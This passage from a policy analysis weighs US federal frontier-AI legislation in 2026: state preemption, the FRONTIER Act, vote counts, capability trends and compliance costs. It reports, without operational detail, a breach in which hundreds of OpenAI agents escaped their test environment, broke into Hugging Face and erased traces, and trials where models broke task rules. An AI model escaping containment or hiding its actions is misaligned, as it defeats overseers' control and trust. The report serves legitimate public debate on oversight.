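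Supporters of a national rule can also argue that frontier safety is a national matter. Developers do not train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's training rules would in effect bind the whole country, including people who never voted for them. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, agreed at the same debate that Congress should lead, but he wants it to copy the strongest state protections into federal law. Courts would then resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rule that federal law prevails where a company cannot obey both federal and state law.

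### The arguments for state experimentation

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test ideas before Congress adopts them. The similarities between SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act support his view. The June draft included California's 15-day deadline, and the July bill uses New York's 72-hour deadline.

Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, met strong opposition from the White House. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents to a state office within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Developers of large chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child-protection plan. In February, the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill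 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in that month's draft. They warned that the industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December. The objection is even stronger against the FRONTIER Act's clause, which is narrower but never expires.

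However, state experiments work best when the effects of a mistake stay within one state, and the effects of a model's release or an epidemic would spread further. Few states can hire people able to judge a frontier developer's safety tests. Fiefia himself accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and mainly wants states to keep authority over child safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let states keep most of that authority.

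The narrower clause won over some critics of the June draft. In July, Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited preemption to the risks the act addresses. ARI remained critical because the bill would still displace state safeguards.

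A federal floor keeps the benefits of state experiments but gives companies much less certainty, since any state could go further at any time. Its value to industry would depend on how strict Congress made it, because states would have less reason to add to strong federal duties.

### Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu

Jay Obernolte has long argued for a national standard and has not endorsed Trahan's changes. After the election he still hoped the House would pass the summer legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The bill it describes would fund CAISI at $100 million a year, which matches the June package better than the FRONTIER Act.

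In less than six months, Lori Trahan has moved from supporting a three-year freeze on state AI laws to supporting a federal floor. Her support for preemption drew opposition at home in Massachusetts, where ARI ran advertisements urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance her revision without Obernolte. Democrats could pass it in the House without him next year, but his name on the bill might help attract Republican senators.

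Ted Lieu accepts preemption in principle. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that on 9 November he asked companies whether they wanted one government or fifty to regulate them, but also said he would reject a federal ceiling. The testing and audit bill he is drafting would set a federal floor. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so his view should carry more weight in January.

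### The votes before and after 3 January

In the November election, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they need four Republicans to end debate if no Democrat defects.

Overriding a veto would require many more Republican votes. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans have sponsored safety bills, but far fewer than needed have shown they would defy Trump over one.

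AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry and has encouraged it to police itself. He might sign a law that displaced state rules in exchange for light duties on the industry. The FRONTIER Act as introduced includes the preemption he asked for in March, but it also creates the kind of new federal regulator he told Congress to avoid. A version that set only a federal minimum, which states could exceed, would keep the regulator but lose most of the preemption, so he seems more likely to veto it.

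Republicans control both chambers until 3 January, which gives Obernolte a reason to hurry. Democrats have a reason to wait, because they can probably write a stricter bill after that date, and Senate Republicans cannot reach 60 votes without them. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If a bill reached him after about 22 December, Congress would end before his time ran out. He could then kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress could not override this pocket veto.

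Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame duck session too. Kennedy planned that day to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

The state elections may make the fight over preemption harder to settle. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states write AI laws, companies will be more eager for a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules, and Democrats in Congress will have more state laws to defend.

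### Which committee would write the law

A new committee could handle AI bills that are now split among several committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against such a panel to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint House-Senate committee but lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

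A select committee would help only if the House let it send bills to the floor. Otherwise it could hold hearings, but the existing committees would still write the law. Creating one could also delay the sponsors while members argued over who sat on it.

House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to tell Congress what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions, but as an informal group it cannot mark up bills.

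### What the polls measured

An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". AP's report quotes that answer but not the full question. In an NBC exit poll on 3 November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues paraphrase the question. The result does not separate worry about AI from anger about data centers.

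Both results suggest that members can support some AI regulation without much fear of voters. Neither question covered preemption, audits or a pause, so a senator cannot use the polls to decide which bill to support.

### Different bills, different coalitions

An audit bill overlaps most with existing state law, so its sponsors cannot avoid the fight over preemption. Its natural supporters are safety groups, auditors and companies willing to accept duties in exchange for a uniform rule. Those companies would gain less from a federal floor, because states could still set stricter rules. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, even with the stronger preemption clause.

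A stop power raises the preemption question much less, because the California and New York laws don't let any official shut down a model. It can attract national-security Republicans and Democrats who distrust the companies. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also asked for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The main disagreement is over who should control a shutdown. Lieu would give an official the power to order one, while Kennedy's bill would leave control with the companies. His bill may be easier for opponents of regulation to accept, but it would not help if a company refused to act.

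A pause has the narrowest support in Congress. Its backers include Bernie Sanders, his allies, and campaigners who want all frontier development to stop. It offers AI companies nothing in return, and many lawmakers who favor audits would oppose it because they want development to continue under rules. Public worry about the speed of AI could widen support for a pause, especially after another serious incident.

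Controls on chip exports could pass faster because members can attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding chip restrictions this year. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

Chip controls also avoid the disputes that slow safety bills. States do not run export policy, so no state law is at stake. The Commerce Department already has the authority and staff to enforce the controls, and Congress has exempted export rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

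Sponsors of a frontier safety law could also try to attach it to the annual defense bill, but lawmakers can still disagree over what goes into a must-pass bill. In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to that year's defense bill, but dropped it after members of both parties objected.

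## The argument for legislating at once

People who want Congress to act immediately mostly rely on one argument, though few of them set it out in full:

1. The capabilities of frontier models grow faster than Congress and federal agencies ordinarily make law.
2. Some of the harms these models could cause cannot be undone.
3. Companies that compete with one another will not reliably restrain themselves.
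4. A law passed now would reduce the risk.
5. Congress should therefore pass one without waiting for complete technical standards.

The conclusion that Congress should act at once does not determine what kind of law it should pass. A duty to report incidents and a halt to all frontier development would both count as acting at once, but the reporting duty requires much less evidence to justify.

### The appeals to Congress

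The best-known appeal came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

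Hinton said that lawmakers had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years, where they once expected it in 30 or 50, and that AI has begun to design better AI. His one-year estimate is an expert's judgment, not a calculation. If he is right, the year ends in mid-September 2027. Even if the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, its audits would come too late. Only its incident reports, disclosures about new models and emergency orders could be in operation by Hinton's deadline.

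Sanders invited both parties to the briefing, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), an account of NBC's reporting by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be serious, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. He tried to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

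Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a more limited appeal the day after the briefing. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) asked Congress to require incident reports, guarantee access for independent auditors, and set binding standards for risky tests inside the companies. He wrote that the Hugging Face breach was no reason to panic, and he did not ask for a pause.

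On 9 September, OpenAI had also called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

### Capability growth and the legislative clock

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July. It was still there on 4 December, 134 days later.

The usual measure of model improvement over such a period is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. This length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If it doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months.

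The choice of T matters a great deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, put the doubling time at 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The table applies all three rates to the FRONTIER Act, again assuming the president signs it on 1 March 2027.

| Period | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July to 4 December 2026, in committee | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
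| 4 December 2026 to 1 March 2028, when large developers must have hired their first auditors | 34 times | 13 times | 5 times |
| 4 December 2026 to 1 June 2029, when the first IVO assessment might arrive | 1,200 times | 180 times | 25 times |

At the four-month rate, if a model could do 16-hour tasks today, its successors could do 215-hour tasks, more than five working weeks, by the time the auditors started. The last row mainly shows that such projections are of little use over 30 months, since its highest figure is almost 50 times its lowest. All three rates come from past models, and METR's tasks have become unreliable for measuring the newest ones.

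Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with much uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this.

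Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the measure may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the forecasts by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favor tasks that are tidier than real work and that software can mark as right or wrong. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published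 comparable detail, so his evidence does not contradict METR's finding about that company.

Two other tests support Naam's general point. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave agents realistic work in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, with an eight-hour limit on each task. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters lowered some of the scores. In November, METR added longer, more open-ended tasks to its suite. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. METR's researchers still titled that update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

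Many forecasters also expect a longer wait for the most powerful systems. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute set a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Forecasts of AGI are only loosely relevant to safety law, since OpenAI's agents were far from meeting this definition when they broke into Hugging Face.

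A thirteenfold rise in task length would not mean a thirteenfold rise in danger, for several reasons:

- METR's tasks mostly involve software. Someone who wants to start an epidemic also needs materials, a laboratory and manual skill, and a model that can write code for five weeks supplies none of them.
- A horizon marks the point where a model fails half the time. That is too unreliable for a hospital, but a hacker who can try again cheaply may not mind.
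- Defenders get better tools too. A bank can use the same model to find and fix the weaknesses that a criminal would look for.
- Danger depends on what a model does as well as what it can do. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in SemiAnalysis's test, the models broke at least one of the task's rules, Tamindir reports. Longer tasks would give such models more chances to do damage, but better training might make the violations rarer.

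Danger could also rise suddenly. A small improvement might let a model complete the last difficult step of an attack, so officials could see models improve for several years without causing harm and then face a serious incident.

Capabilities therefore probably do advance faster than lawmaking, though nobody can say by how much. Even at the slowest rate in the table, task length would grow fivefold before the auditors started. Naam's data suggest slower growth in real work, but the FRONTIER Act's process is slow enough that models would still change a good deal in the meantime. Fast growth is also a reason to write laws that do not go out of date. A rule that bans models with a particular benchmark score may be obsolete within a year, while a duty to report the theft of a model's weights would apply just as well to a model ten times as capable.

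### Harms that cannot be undone

Congress can repair most policy mistakes, for example by compensating people who lose money or rewriting a failed rule. But it could not bring back people who died in an epidemic or retrieve an open-weight model after thousands of people had copied it. If a system escaped human control entirely, Congress might have no later opportunity to legislate.

Many people who make this argument estimate the probability of the worst outcomes. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). It also reports that at Sanders's event in April, Tegmark thought the risk of civilization collapsing was probably much higher than 20 percent if AI went unregulated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said last year that AI's future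 had a 1 in 4 chance of going "really, really badly", AP reports.

These numbers are personal estimates of events that have never happened, so nobody can check them against past results. They also describe different outcomes. Amodei's phrase might cover a dictatorship or mass unemployment as well as extinction. A skeptic can fairly refuse to base a law on these estimates, but the claim that some harms are permanent does not depend on them. Deaths from an epidemic, for example, would be permanent whether its probability was 20 percent or 0.1 percent.

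A better objection is that delaying AI development can also do permanent harm. If more capable AI would help researchers find a cure a year sooner, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of patients whom the earlier cure would have saved. Permanent harm alone is therefore not enough reason to choose either acting or waiting. It most strongly supports measures that would reduce the risk of disaster without delaying useful research.

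The harm so far has been reversible. The July accounts of the Hugging Face breach describe no deaths, and OpenAI says it contained the agents, though Hinton called the breach a "little Chernobyl". The breach is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents for several days, but weak evidence that such a loss would be permanent.

### Restraint among competitors

A company that stops to make its model safer bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Its competitors can use the time to catch up. Each company might want all of them to slow down but still be unwilling to go first.

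Anthropic changed its rules for roughly this reason. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped that promise, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI similarly revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

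Some insiders say that AI companies are proceeding against their better judgment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September that the industry understood the potential risks but was moving ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Coxon had access that outsiders lack, but one departing researcher may not be typical.

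The companies can answer that OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay this autumn showed restraint that no statute required. They also have a strong incentive to avoid a disaster that could bankrupt them. But that incentive is limited, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. No AI developer could pay for most of the $13 trillion in harm from an epidemic that killed a million people.

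The pauses also followed months of incidents and public criticism, so they show what companies do under pressure more than what they would do without it. Carson adds that outsiders learned the details of the July breach on OpenAI's terms. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated it, but OpenAI decided whether and when they could do so and what they could examine.

The same problem affects the measurement of progress. An outsider who looks only at released models can reasonably argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only with data from Anthropic's unreleased models. He quotes Cotra, who concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, a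 threshold that Anthropic set and can change.

OpenAI's call for mandatory rules fits this account, because a company that fears being undercut should want a law that binds its rivals. It also fits the less flattering explanation that OpenAI expects to benefit commercially, since a large developer can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a single federal law might relieve it of stricter state laws.

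Members of Congress cannot know the companies' motives, but they can look at who would pay. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duty, the continuing assessment, for the largest companies, which would give start-ups an advantage. If a large developer supported licenses that every small company had to buy, Congress would have more reason to suspect it of acting in its own interest. A selfish motive would not make the developer's claims about risk false, but lawmakers should not count them as independent confirmation.

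### What a law passed now could change

The July breach had warning signs. According to Carson, a series of incidents began in May and ended with hundreds of agents working together to escape their test environment and erase traces of what they had done. If the law had required OpenAI to report the earlier incidents, federal officials might have heard about the problem up to two months before the attack. They could have asked what OpenAI was doing to contain its agents.

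That is only a possibility, since OpenAI may not have recognized the early incidents as serious, and a bill that leaves "loss of control" undefined would have given it a reason not to report them. A report also prevents nothing unless someone who understands it acts on it. Carson wants companies to preserve their logs and the records of what their agents did, so that investigators can reconstruct events. The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it in July, requires a report to include the incident's date, why it is serious and whether it involved internal use. It does not require companies to keep the logs, though the under secretary could require more information by rule. Congress could add that duty in a sentence, without a new technical standard.

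The FRONTIER Act counts most of its deadlines from the date of enactment. If Congress passed it three months later, large developers would hire their auditors three months later too. Critics can object that speed in Congress achieves little if the law's main duties begin a year later, but passing the law later would delay those duties further. A law that relies on standards gives Congress a reason to hurry, because the drafting and licensing cannot properly begin until somebody has the authority and a deadline to do them.

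This reasoning supports passing a law within months more strongly than passing one in December. If Congress waited from December to February so that the new majority could improve the text, METR's measure would rise by about 41 percent at the four-month doubling rate. That is a real drawback, but a bill that closed the gap on logs or made assessors' corrections compulsory could easily justify the delay. A two-year delay would be much harder to defend.

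Foreign competition, which makes an American pause risky, matters little for incident reports, because they would not slow an American company down.

### How much each measure has to assume

A simple inequality shows why the same facts can justify one measure and not another. Let p be the chance of a disaster during the period in which delay would leave the public uncovered, r the share of that chance that the measure would remove, L the harm from the disaster and C the cost of having the measure in force for that period. Acting early is worthwhile if

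p × r × L > C.

Suppose Congress is deciding whether to act a year sooner against the risk of an epidemic that would do $13 trillion of harm. A reporting duty that costs the industry $50 million a year and removes only 1 percent of the risk is worth having if the chance of the epidemic that year is above about 0.04 percent. A pause that costs $200 billion and removes half the risk is worth having only if the chance is above about 3 percent. These figures are invented, except for the value of a life used to calculate the $13 trillion, but a pause would plausibly cost thousands of times as much as a reporting system, so a far higher probability of disaster is needed to justify it.

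The comparison changes for people who fear extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, the pause would be worthwhile even if the probability of disaster were only about 1 in 260,000, so its cost would hardly matter and the disagreement would be about r. If a pause in the United States alone let a more careless foreign developer take the lead, r could be negative, and then no probability of disaster would justify the pause. Someone who shares all of Hinton's fears could oppose an American pause for that reason but support one that China joined.

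| Measure | What its supporters have to show |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Serious incidents happen, and companies may not disclose them |
| Audits with guaranteed access | Companies' own accounts are incomplete, and competent auditors can find what is missing |
| A power to stop a model | A danger could develop faster than Congress can respond, and officials could recognize it |
| A pause on frontier development | Development is dangerous before anyone can identify a particular dangerous model, and stopping it in the United States would lower the risk overall |

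The case for incident reports holds even if progress is slow and the harm is reversible. The Hugging Face breach was a serious incident, and Naam could accept a duty to report such incidents without changing his view of the charts. A stop power is harder to justify, because it is useful only if officials can judge a danger quickly and correctly. A pause is the hardest to justify, since it would stop work on models that nobody has found to be dangerous.

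Carson's three requests also differ in how soon Congress could meet them. It could require incident reports and auditors' access now, but complete standards for risky internal tests would have to wait for agreed methods. Meanwhile, reports and audits would give lawmakers a better estimate of p. Repeated reports of developers losing control of their models would strengthen the case for a pause, while few reports of serious incidents over several years would weaken it.

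## The argument that hasty rules do more harm than good

A law is hasty if Congress passes it before getting information that would change what the law should require. Congress can act quickly without being hasty. It could debate for only a week before requiring developers to report stolen model weights, because nothing researchers learn next year is likely to make that duty a mistake. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act but was still hasty about high-risk systems, because it fixed the starting date before anyone had written the standards. Even a mild law that only required companies to publish their scores on one benchmark would be hasty if researchers were about to show that the benchmark was full of errors.

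People who want Congress to wait should therefore be able to name the information they are waiting for and explain how it could change the rule. Waiting for NIST to finish its guidance on evaluations would meet that standard. House Speaker Mike Johnson's warnings have been vaguer. On 13 September he said that Congress should resist an "emergency moratorium" and that "It's got to be done right" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). After Trump met AI executives later that month, Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). He has shown more urgency about American leadership in AI. In a March speech, he called inaction "unacceptable" and promised to "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026).

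Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, replied the same day that Speaker Johnson had no need to worry about Congress failing to act, since "That's kind of all they do", according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Cox did not want a moratorium either, but he wanted the federal government to do much more. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, also call for decisive action now, from Congress, not the states.

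Johnson was arguing against a moratorium. His warning applies much less to incident reports and audits, which would let development continue.

### Whether Congress knows enough to write the rule

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares predicting AI's course in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996. It wants Congress to leave AI generally free and respond narrowly to specific problems, such as cybersecurity. John Chisholm makes a related argument in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. He argues that many feared harms never appear, while the harms that do occur are often ones few people foresaw, so rules written in advance tend to miss them.

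One reply is that Congress doesn't have to write the technical details. An April opinion article, Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), concedes that Congress cannot write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with frontier systems. It proposes that Congress set lasting principles and direct NIST to develop the tests. That would keep a bad test out of the statute, but NIST has no agreed pass mark for dangerous capabilities either. Chisholm's point about unforeseen harms is a good argument for incident reports, because a company can report an incident that no legislator predicted.

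Cato's analysts do not oppose every federal law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced state laws. After the election, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026) recommended light regulation that addresses "core concerns". In the Washington Examiner, Londono warned against rigid rules that could smother the technology before people fully understand its benefits. A narrow reporting law would be compatible with most of these views.

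California shows how waiting can change a rule. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI, and commissioned a report from experts. The law that followed, SB 53, drew heavily on the report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it left out several of the earlier bill's requirements, including

- safety procedures before training;
- annual third-party audits;
- a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents;
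- the ability to shut a model down completely.

California probably had not learned that these duties were mistakes. By July 2026, members of Congress from both parties were proposing the last three again, in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Politics may explain the change just as well as the expert report does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

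### The Collingridge dilemma and the value of waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in gasoline.

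Opponents of hasty rules rely on the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that we know too little about a technology early on. The second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used, is a reason to act early, because businesses, hospitals and government offices are coming to depend on frontier models while Congress waits. Collingridge favored making decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than waiting for all the facts. In AI law, that would favor reporting duties, sunset clauses and thresholds that an agency can raise or lower.

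*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. A government can postpone a dam and still build it next year, but it cannot restore the valley once the dam is built. Waiting for more information therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value, and this can justify delay even if building the dam looks slightly better on today's evidence.

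Suppose Congress has to choose between two safety tests, and research due in a year will show which one works. If it chooses now, it has a 50 percent chance of making a mistake that would cost $4 billion. Waiting is worth 0.5 × $4 billion, or $2 billion, minus any harm that a law would have prevented during the year. If an agency could correct the mistake for $200 million, waiting would be worth at most $100 million. Making a law easy to amend therefore removes most of the reason to delay it.

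Option value can also favor an early law. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supported holding back on development because it could not be undone. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is similar, because nobody can recall the copies. A law is easier to reverse because Congress can repeal it, though with difficulty.

### Whether early rules are hard to repeal

Chisholm warns that a comprehensive law drafted during today's alarm "could harden premature assumptions into law". He gives the example of drones, which federal rules require operators to keep within sight unless they get a waiver. A 2025 proposal to loosen this rule had still not taken effect in October 2026. He adds that regulators may be slow to relax a rule because they are less likely to be blamed for delay. If they approve a drug that kills someone, Congress holds hearings, but nobody can identify the people who died because a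 drug was delayed.

Repealing a federal AI law would normally take the same 60 Senate votes as passing one. Companies that had already paid to comply might also defend the law, because it would burden new competitors.

Recent AI laws have been easier to change than this suggests. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one this year, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. But both changes came before the main duties applied, so they do not show that legislators would loosen a rule companies had followed for years.

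A sunset clause would reduce the danger, because the law would expire unless its supporters found the votes to renew it. But a useful law could also lapse during an unrelated dispute in Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a rule that proved too strict would be easier to correct than one that proved too weak.

### Compliance costs, large companies and open models

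Many costs of following a law are roughly fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's budget. Chisholm argues that the largest companies can absorb costs that would put start-ups out of business or scare them off. Townhall, a conservative website, claims that new AI rules could create an oligopoly and crush open-source models.

Some writers on the left share the suspicion. In the American Prospect article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call mass panic the most hostile setting for sound policy. They object to Amodei's suggestion that the biggest companies coordinate their pace, and say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to be forming a cartel through a self-regulatory standards body. They also suggest that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason for a slowdown. Their worry about a cartel is a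 reason for Congress to write the duties itself, because a statute would bind competitors without a private agreement.

The usual reply to the worry about start-ups is that the laws exempt them. A company that trains only models with 10^26 operations or fewer has no safety duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Training a model at that threshold costs about $100 million according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), or in the high tens of millions according to *SB 53 FAQs*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* interprets SB 53 as designed to regulate only systems that pose risks to society as a whole. A frontier developer with little revenue would still have duties under the FRONTIER Act, but only to report incidents and publish a report on each new model.

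The exemption is less clear for a small company that modifies someone else's large open-weight model. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the count of operations includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A start-up might fear that a small change would make it responsible for the whole model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes ignoring fine-tuning that uses less than 15 percent of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that much compute would cost about $15 million, more than most small companies could afford.

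Townhall's concern about open models is most persuasive against a shutdown duty, because a developer cannot turn off copies on other people's computers. It is much less persuasive against a duty to report stolen weights, because weights that are already public cannot be stolen.

Estimates of compliance costs are few and rough. The nearest official figure for a federal frontier rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a Commerce Department proposal that would have required quarterly reports. The bureau expected reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, according to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours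 a year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California study that Rinehart cites, each would pay about $33,500 a year.

| Duty | Estimated cost to one company | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly federal reports | About $33,500 a year | Calculated from Rinehart |
| Quarterly federal reports, by an outside executive's estimate | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | Rinehart |
| Audit lasting from several weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
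| Deeper audit lasting many months | $1 million or more | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Auditing with continuous access | Several million dollars a year | *Frontier AI Auditing* |

Trade groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. The higher estimate in the table comes from Peko Wan, whose company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so it isn't based on experience of training frontier models. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company, which is at best a check on plausibility. Official paperwork estimates can be wrong in either direction. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

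The audit figures have what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "very high uncertainty", but they are small compared with a frontier developer's budget. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.3 percent of that. A very large developer spends at least $3.3 billion a year, so a $5 million assessment would be 0.15 percent of its spending. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs.

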